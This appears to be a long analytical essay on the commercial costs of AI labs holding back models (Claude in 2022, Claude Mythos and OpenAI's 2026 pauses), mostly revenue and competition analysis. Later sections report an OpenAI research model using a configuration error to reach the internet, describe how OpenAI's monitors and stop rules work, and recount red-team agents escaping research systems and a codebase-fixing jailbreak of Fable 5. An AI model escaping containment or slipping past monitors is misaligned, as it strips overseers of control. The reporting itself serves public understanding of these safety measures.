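This account comes from four people whom Reuters did not name. It agrees with a February 2023 New York Times report, which described the same two-week rush and said that executives feared a rival would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready and wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4. OpenAI has not confirmed that a rumor about Anthropic set the date, and Schulman did not answer Reuters' request for comment. The rush is well established, and the link to Anthropic is probable. The March 2023 date is less certain, because officials considered it "at one point"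 and it may never have become a plan.

Since 2023, some people have made a stronger claim, that OpenAI's staff had seen Claude or heard how good it was. The claim seems to come from online discussions of Anthropic's own statement. One participant guessed that ChatGPT came about largely because someone had seen a demonstration of Claude, but put the chance of this at only about 30%. The claim is plausible, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI less than two years earlier and people at the two companies knew one another, but there is no first-hand testimony for it. The Reuters sources mention only rumors about a project.

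Even without a leak, OpenAI had reason to suspect that Anthropic had a chatbot. In April 2022 Anthropic published a paper on training a helpful and harmless conversational assistant with human feedback, the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Anyone who read it knew that Anthropic had a chat model and could guess that a product might follow.

If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI rushed to launch before Anthropic, which says it had decided not to go first. Anthropic disclosed the hold only after it had ended, so OpenAI could see signs of a competitor's project but had no way to know that Anthropic was holding it back. A public promise to wait in 2022 might have taken some of the pressure off OpenAI, or it might equally have encouraged OpenAI to take its time and launch a better product.

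### Whether waiting gained the world a few months

Amodei's estimate of "a few months" agrees with the head start calculated above. If a public Claude would have set off the same reaction as ChatGPT, Anthropic delayed the race by 11 to 24 weeks. If the reaction would have been weaker, the delay achieved less, because there was less of a race to postpone.

The answer changes if the comparison is with a world in which Anthropic never built Claude. OpenAI would then have heard no rumor of it in November 2022 and might have launched its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks later than it did. On this reading, Anthropic's project made the race start earlier, even though the company had not yet released Claude.

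| Compared with | Effect on the start of the race | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releasing Claude in mid-2022 | 11 to 24 weeks later | Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT |
| Anthropic never building Claude | Up to 15 weeks earlier | Rumors about Anthropic set ChatGPT's date, and OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4 |

Both rows can be true. Amodei can fairly rely on the first, because he was describing a decision about whether to release Claude, which already existed. Critics who think Anthropic sped up the field by training such models at all are arguing about the second. In 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for holding Claude back and contrasted this with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke elsewhere. That contrast is weaker if OpenAI hurried partly because it feared Anthropic.

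Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that a couple of companies could see how powerful the models had become while the public could not. Google also had an unreleased chatbot, and OpenAI had two unreleased models. By holding Claude back, Anthropic could therefore delay the public's awareness of these capabilities only until another company released a model.

The delay was useful to the extent that someone did safety work during it. If Claude had been winning customers in the summer of 2022, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to release GPT-4 that autumn, before red-teaming and retraining had made its answers safer. Avoiding that early release is the most concrete benefit of the delay, though this too is a guess. Anthropic used the time for research on its own model, and in December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticize and correct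 its own answers against written principles. If it had released Claude, it would probably still have done some of that work, but part of its small staff would have been busy serving customers.

### Claude and ChatGPT four years later

Anthropic never caught up among consumers. In May 2025, Claude's chatbot had only 2% of ChatGPT's traffic, according to figures from the web-analytics firm Similarweb in Mediafax's Romanian report *Anthropic explodează* (2025). That September, in the week Anthropic announced a valuation of $183 billion, Weber and Renbarger (2025) wrote in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that the company still had to prove its consumer appeal. In June 2026, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott told MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Sensor Tower's estimate from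 the same period was more favorable to Claude, but it still gave ChatGPT more than four times as many users.

Businesses behaved differently. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 how companies divided their spending on language models. Its exact percentages deserve some suspicion because it has an interest in the result, but Anthropic's accounts broadly support the estimate. Financial Express reported from the prospectus that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

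| Measure | Date | Claude or Anthropic | ChatGPT or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of global assistant users (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 10.3% | 46.4% |
| Share of business spending on language models (Menlo Ventures) | 2023 | 12% | 50% |
| Share of business spending on language models (Menlo Ventures) | 2025 | 40% | 27% |
| Company revenue | 2024 | $386 million | $3.7 billion |

Revenue comparisons need care because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud companies as its own sales, while OpenAI deducts Microsoft's share first. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice.

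The consumer lead mattered little to these customers because they choose models by testing them. A programmer choosing a model for a company's software tries several on the actual task, and a familiar name counts for less than whether the code works. Claude did especially well at writing code. Amodei told Kamath that this was partly because Anthropic's own staff write software all day. They built the coding tool Claude Code for themselves before the company sold it, and an upgrade to it in late 2025 shifted the rivalry in Anthropic's favor, Daily Sabah reported. OpenAI has since put more people and money into its own coding product.

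The way businesses pay also helped, because Anthropic's sales could grow without new customers if existing ones used more. Of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, about $3.8 billion came from customers who paid for what they used and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that by the end of May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, and Singh's *Anthropic* (2026) called it a $1.5 trillion company. Holding Claude back may still have hurt Anthropic, which might otherwise have won both consumers and businesses. But a hit chatbot in 2022 might also have taken up the processors and the few dozen people that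 the company later used to win business customers, and there is no way to test that.

Anthropic's lack of a mass audience of its own still costs it money. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, or $351 million in all. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Hundreds of millions of people come to OpenAI directly, so it depends much less on other companies to find customers. However, any AI developer with many business customers usually sells to them through the big cloud companies.

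## The cost of holding back Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic had no sales to lose when it held back the first Claude in 2022, but by 2026 it was earning billions of dollars a quarter. It published its accounts in a share prospectus that October, and it let outside researchers study how quickly it was improving its models. Outsiders can therefore use its published sales figures to estimate how much holding back Mythos cost, although they still have to guess what an earlier release would have added.

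### From February to June

Amodei dates Anthropic's first Mythos-class models to February 2026. The public first heard of them through material about the new model that Anthropic left exposed in its website system. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap*, the company blamed "human error" and acknowledged that the model was a "step change".

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a limited release for organizations that protect important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available and that many partners had already been using it for several weeks. A version fit for outside users therefore existed by about mid-March.

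Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The model had strict limits on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 the same day with some of those limits removed, but only for a small group of partners working on cyber defense and infrastructure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
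|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has its first Mythos-class models | Its own staff |
| About mid-March | Partners start work with Mythos Preview | Staff and some partners |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | Staff and roughly 50 organizations |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations | Up to 200 organizations, once the new ones pass a security check |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on sale | The general public |
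| 12 June | The US government orders a suspension | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring access | The general public |

The hold lasted between 101 and 128 days if counted from February, depending on which day that month Anthropic first had the model. It lasted about twelve weeks counted from mid-March, and nine weeks counted from the April announcement. Twelve weeks is the best single estimate, because the count from February includes ordinary tuning and testing. Even twelve weeks could be slightly too long, because Anthropic may have trained Fable 5 further during the spring, in which case customers got a better product in June than they could have had in March.

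### What the partners did with the time

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it feared cyberattacks. It wrote that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same ability before long and wanted defenders to fix their software first.

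Anthropic also needed safeguards that could recognize and block dangerous answers, and it planned to test them on a less capable Opus model. The programmer Simon Willison sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), while the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the episode as "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*.

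The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The input price was more than eight times what Anthropic had charged for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier.

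Some of the flaws were very old. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to take complete control of a machine. Maintainers fixed all of these before Anthropic described them.

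By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now checking each flaw, telling the people responsible for the software and getting a repair to users. The announcement did not include a count of repairs. Amodei has since claimed that many companies secured their systems before models like this became widely available. That is plausible, but the 10,000 figure is weak evidence for it, because attackers can still use a flaw that has been found but not fixed.

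The 150 organizations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Because they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and Fable 5 went on sale a week after the announcement, most gained little or no time from the hold. They could, however, use Mythos Preview for security work that Fable 5 would often refuse.

### The safeguards on Fable 5

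On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, that it had not yet built them, and that it knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 seven days later. Either the safeguards were almost finished on 2 June or Anthropic accepted safeguards that fell short of the standard it had described.

Anthropic's later account fits both explanations. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on 12 June, Anthropic wrote that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually, and relied on monitoring to catch them quickly.

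These protections cost Anthropic money even after the hold ended. Many users complained that the filters blocked too much. When the biology filter stopped a request, Fable 5 passed it to a weaker model. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that an August update cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that the change had "real costs" with customers. Security professionals could apply for looser limits, and in October Anthropic expanded that program to three levels of access.

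### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. According to The Free Press Journal, the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to apply it selectively, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

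According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5 by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and argued that the flaws it turned up were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small. It objected to how the government had acted but still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a fair and transparent law governed the process.

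The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules, and customers began to regain access on 1 July. The suspension lasted 18 days from order to repeal. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounded this down to two weeks, while *Fable’s Return and Fallout* rounded it up to three.

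This forced delay is not part of the hold, but it affects the sales comparison because the public had Fable 5 for only three days before July. Comparisons of Anthropic's revenue before and after the release should therefore use 1 July as the dividing line.

### Amodei's own estimate

Amodei described the cost on 21 October in a reply to Nathan Calvin on X, most of which Mowshowitz reproduced. He listed the Mythos hold third among the decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially, and wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He also thought releasing the model to everyone would have made far more economic sense. This is the developer's own estimate, and Amodei did not name the rival or the test he used to measure the lead.

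Amodei was answering a critic, so he had reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Five days later, Anthropic filed a prospectus for investors, who would prefer the sacrifice to be small. Mowshowitz read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and thought the company was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

If rivals needed six months to match Mythos, a twelve-week hold used up almost half of Anthropic's lead in released models, and a four-month hold used up two-thirds. If they needed only three months, the twelve-week hold used up nearly all of it. "A significant chunk" is a fair description for any lead of a few months. It is unclear whether Anthropic had a lead of several months, which depends on what its rivals released that spring.

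### Revenue during and after the hold

Anthropic announced an annual revenue run rate of $14 billion on 12 February 2026, more than $30 billion on 6 April and more than $47 billion in May. These rates equal monthly sales of about $1.2 billion, $2.5 billion and $3.9 billion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, is the better source because it reports revenue the company booked. Anthropic left the run-rate figure blank in that version. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* quotes revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026 and $11.56 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter. The third-quarter figure is less firm because Anthropic gave it to prospective investors and did not include it in the filing's results, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* noted.

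| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Who could buy a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | – | Nobody outside the early partners |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 145% | Partners; the public for three days |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | 45% | The public |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Anthropic did better while it kept its strongest model off the market. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the company's longer-term growth at about tenfold a year, or 78% a quarter. Sales grew much faster than that during the hold and much more slowly after it.

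But growth during a hold does not show that the hold cost nothing, since nobody knows how much more Anthropic would have sold with Mythos on the market. The company attributed its growth to demand for Claude, wider use by businesses and new products such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork, according to The Tribune. Customers would have wanted those products anyway, and a stronger model might have made them spend more. Anthropic's valuation also rose, from about $380 billion in April, according to Nolan's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026), to $965 billion by the end of May, but investors might have paid more for a company that was selling Mythos.

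The slower third quarter doesn't show that Fable 5 sold poorly either. Mowshowitz blamed it on several things, including disappointing Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and complaints about Fable's data retention. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

A shortage of processors would have limited what an earlier release could earn. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been unwilling to supply all the computing capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Mythos was presumably expensive to run, given its price. If Anthropic had sold it widely in April, it might have had to ration its other models, and some of the revenue from Mythos would only have replaced revenue from those models.

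The third quarter's 45% growth can still serve as a rough ceiling if all of it came from having a Mythos-class model on general sale. This probably overstates Fable 5's effect, because Anthropic also launched Opus 5 that quarter. The table applies 45%, and two lower shares, to Anthropic's sales during the hold, assuming sales were spread evenly within each quarter. It also assumes a 50% profit margin. Computing and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, but that probably includes research, so serving customers should cost somewhat less.

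| Start of the hold | Actual sales until 9 June | Lost profit if Mythos had added 10% to sales | 25% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | $8.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Mid-March | $9.6 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 1 February | $11.9 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.7 billion |

A loss of between $0.5 billion and $1.2 billion seems most likely, given the shortage of processors and the other launches. The hold may therefore have cost about as much as Anthropic's operating income in the second quarter, which was $974 million and the first quarterly profit in the filing. Anthropic could afford this, since it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

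Any customers who left for good would add to the cost of the delay. At third-quarter sales levels, losing 1% of the business for a year would reduce profit by roughly another $340 million. There is little sign that many left. By September, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even counting those who had cut back or left. However, a loss of a few percent would be hard to detect in a total growing that fast.

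By the same method, the 18-day suspension cost $0.1 billion to $0.5 billion in profit. Many customers probably went back to the Opus models in the meantime, since they'd had only three days to build anything on Fable 5.

### What rivals had released by June

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. In May the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview had completed the same number when the institute first tested it. So on this test at least, the public could use a model as capable as Mythos 47 days before Anthropic sold one, Fable 5.

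Ten runs are too few to show that the two models were equal. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. The test also covers only one kind of cyberattack, while most of Anthropic's customers buy models to write software and do office work.

Anthropic described its rivals' abilities differently depending on the occasion. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, so it evidently did not think GPT-5.5 was one. Ten days later, when it wanted the suspension lifted, it stressed that GPT-5.5 could do what the Fable 5 jailbreak had shown. Both statements can be true, because the jailbreak involved only simple flaws. The forecast turned out to be too long for at least one skill. In October, four months after the forecast, Anthropic acknowledged that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly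 matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, as Constantin reported.

OpenAI must have begun work on GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic announced the hold, so the hold changed only which model customers saw first. If Anthropic had released Mythos in mid-March, it would have had no rival for about five weeks, until GPT-5.5 came out. Even a February 1 launch would have put it less than twelve weeks ahead.

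Amodei's "several-month" lead is too long if GPT-5.5 truly matched Mythos. It may be right if Mythos was clearly better at other kinds of work. There is some support for that in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where Mowshowitz accepted that the record of publicly released models could be read as showing a sudden jump at Mythos, though he doubted that reading. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 internally before April, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was shorter than the dates suggest.

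### Using the model in-house

Anthropic's staff could keep using Mythos during the hold, as OpenAI's staff had done with GPT-4. Anthropic's researchers had Mythos from February, and they use the company's models to write code, run experiments and help build the next model.

Anthropic regards using AI models to improve their successors as central to its future. Mowshowitz described this process, "closing the loop", as the core business plan in the company's prospectus. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop. A company trying to sell shares has reason to make such a plan sound promising, so outside evidence deserves more weight.

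In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on the pace of Anthropic's progress after spending eleven weeks examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI.

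If that pace had applied throughout a four-month hold, Anthropic would have made as much progress as it used to make in eight months. AI would account for about three of the four extra months. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, AI's share would be between one and six months. But these figures are for October, and AI's contribution was still growing, so the benefit between February and June was probably smaller.

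Even the October figure is open to doubt. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The tests consist of tasks with clear answers, so they may make the models look more capable than they are. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal later progress look like acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

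Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It had already criticized Anthropic's staff survey in a review published in May, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

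AI can also speed up one person's work more than the whole laboratory's. Readers discussing an estimate by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gave the example of programmers who spend half their time on code and half on work that AI can't help with. Even instant coding could at most double their output. A twelvefold gain on some tasks can therefore mean only a modest gain for the company.

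Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing that evidence could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

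However large the benefit of using Mythos in-house was, Anthropic would have had most of it without the hold, since its researchers would have used the model just as much if customers had been using it too. The in-house work therefore doesn't make up for the lost sales, though it did help protect Anthropic's internal lead. The hold may have helped the research a little, because processors that would have served Mythos customers were free for other work, and rivals could not train their own models on Mythos's answers. But Anthropic also lost several weeks of feedback from ordinary users, which it told investors was one of the ways it improves its models.

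## What rivals did during the holds of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was holding Mythos back, but OpenAI had begun work on the model long before, so the timing alone doesn't show that the hold prompted the release. The same problem applies to the period between August and November 2026, when OpenAI paused training twice, launched its flagship GPT-6 Astra in stages and shelved the upgrade to it, while Anthropic put off a training run and some releases. Competitors launched something during most of these holds, but the cost of each hold depends on whether any competitor changed its plans because of it and whether customers switched.

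### How to tell whether a rival used a gap

A rival has no time to train a new model during a short hold, but it can bring a launch forward by a few days, cut prices, raise usage limits or run a promotion. It may also gain without doing anything, because its product is available and the other company's isn't. A developer can avoid provoking a response by keeping its hold secret, but it will still lose customers who wanted the delayed model and bought a competitor's instead.

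Four checks help to separate these cases:

1. Find out when the hold became public. A rival that launched before then was probably not responding to it.
2. Compare the rival's new model with the best one the restrained developer was still selling, because customers choose between products they can buy.
3. Look for changes the rival could make quickly, such as prices and usage limits, in the weeks after the announcement.
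4. Look for customers who moved, in company accounts, usage data or surveys. Benchmark scores are weaker evidence because many buyers don't choose the highest scorer.

| Hold or pause | When it applied | When it became public | Competitors' launches in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, apparently over by 18 August | 18 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August); xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
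| OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | 1 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September); Google's Gemini 4 Argon, limited release (30 September) |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September; launch planned for October | 28 September | Gemini 4 Argon (30 September); Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
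| Google restricts access to Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September | 30 September | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | November to January, or longer | 26 October, in its prospectus | Too recent to judge |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Start date not given | 30 November | Too recent to judge |

Only launches in the last column that came after a hold became public could have been responses to it. That rules out both August launches and almost certainly Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released two days after OpenAI's September pause began. The remaining candidates are Argon, which came out two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the November Claude models.

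### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on 18 August, citing both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating. It gave no start date, but if the pause had ended by the announcement, it began no later than 4 August, three days before the Astra result.

The two weeks were only part of the disruption. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each job separately. By 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, so research aimed at making Astra more capable waited longest.

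In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that sales suffered little at the time because work on products for customers continued. She added that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Experts had told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack probably took $4 million to $15 million of computing, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, although the total cost is unknown.

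The new monitoring could cost more. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. It told The Register that customers would not pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

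The 20% overhead applies only to the computing OpenAI monitors, and the company hasn't said how much that is. If that were a quarter of its total computing, the overhead would be 5% of the total, or about 18 days' worth a year. The permanent safeguard would then take up more computing than the two-week pause, which stopped only some of the training.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, published a 186-page risk report days before OpenAI's announcement and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. An estimate that assumes Anthropic trained at full speed while OpenAI paused would therefore overstate OpenAI's loss.

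The contrast between Meta and OpenAI was smaller than PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* implied on the day of OpenAI's August announcement. Meta had released its open-weight model Muse Glimmer eight days earlier, and xAI's Grok 4.6 was also already out. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had itself delayed a Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat.

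### The 11 days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this quickly, but the model still ran for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October.

OpenAI used its pause in frontier training to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded in places, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, said attackers could have exploited the flaw to run their own code on affected machines. OpenAI reported finding no easy route to the internet that agents could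 have hidden from its monitors.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

If OpenAI's eleven-day pause delayed its next model by the pause's full length, and that model would otherwise have taken the lead, OpenAI would lose a little over a fifth of the seven weeks that the median leading model has stayed on top of Epoch AI's index. The delay could be longer, since restarting a large run takes work, or shorter, if OpenAI caught up by giving the run more processors.

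Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on the third day of OpenAI's pause. By Anthropic's own figures, it scored 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of software development by AI agents, against 42.8% for OpenAI's Astra. The pause did not cause this gap, though the timing looked bad for OpenAI. Astra was on sale throughout, and OpenAI could not have finished another flagship in those three days. OpenAI also launched a new product before the pause ended.

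### A shelved flagship and a cheaper substitute

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, quoted by Beaumont, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade to its mid-range model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at writing software, using computers and doing professional work, for a fifth of the standard price. OpenAI also says the model respects users' restrictions, the area where GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, more reliably than the previous Sol.

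| Price per million tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sol's price as a share of Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $10 | $2 | 20% |
| Cached input (text the model has already processed) | $1 | $0.10 | 10% |
| Output | $50 | $10 | 20% |

The discount is larger for agents that reread the same material at every step. A job with a million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 20,000 output tokens costs $2.90 with Astra and $0.49 with Sol, about a sixth as much.

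Astra still does better than Sol on some tasks. It scored highest on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing work, at 68.1%, according to Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance*. An average task cost $23.80 with Astra and $5.47 with Sol. Sol came within 2.1 percentage points of Astra on a test of computer use, at about a seventh of the cost, and matched it on one coding test. All these comparisons came from OpenAI, which was promoting Sol.

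Sol only partly explains how much OpenAI lost, because GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By the end of September, even customers on the cheaper Plus plan could use GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, according to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*. Most people who would have bought the upgrade could keep paying for the original at the same price.

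The table shows a hypothetical group of customers who would have spent $100 million a month on GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had priced it like its predecessor.

| What the customers do instead | Monthly sales to OpenAI | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|
| All use GPT-6 Astra as much as they would have used the upgrade | $100 million | None |
| All move to Sol and use it just as much | $20 million | $80 million |
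| All move to Sol and use it three times as much | $60 million | $40 million |
| All move to a rival | None | $100 million |
| 80% use GPT-6 Astra, 15% move to Sol with the same use, 5% move to a rival | $83 million | $17 million |

The last row is the most realistic, but its percentages are guesses and it probably overstates the cost of the hold. OpenAI must have prepared Sol well before 28 September, so some customers who moved to it would have done so even if GPT-6.1 Astra had been available. The hold caused only the moves by customers who would otherwise have chosen Astra.

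Profit need not fall as much as sales, because a model that sells for a fifth of the price presumably takes much less computing to run. OpenAI was short of processors that month. On 11 September, eight days after Astra's launch, it stopped taking new customers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was straining its capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. For every 10,000 people it turned away, it gave up $2 million a month. That loss came from a shortage of infrastructure, so it should not count as a cost of caution. The shortage also suggests that OpenAI would have struggled to serve much extra demand for a better Astra in October. By moving customers to Sol, OpenAI could serve more of them with the same machines.

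The shelved upgrade may still have been large. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 6.4 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Sol on the DeepSWE coding test and seven points higher on the computer-use test. If Astra had gained 6.4 points on FrontierCode, it would have scored about 49%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and level with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. But the tests differ, a flagship may have less room to improve than a cheaper model, and OpenAI has published no scores for the shelved version. At most, then, OpenAI gave up first place on one test from some point in October until 9 November, and lost some customers who always buy the strongest coding model.

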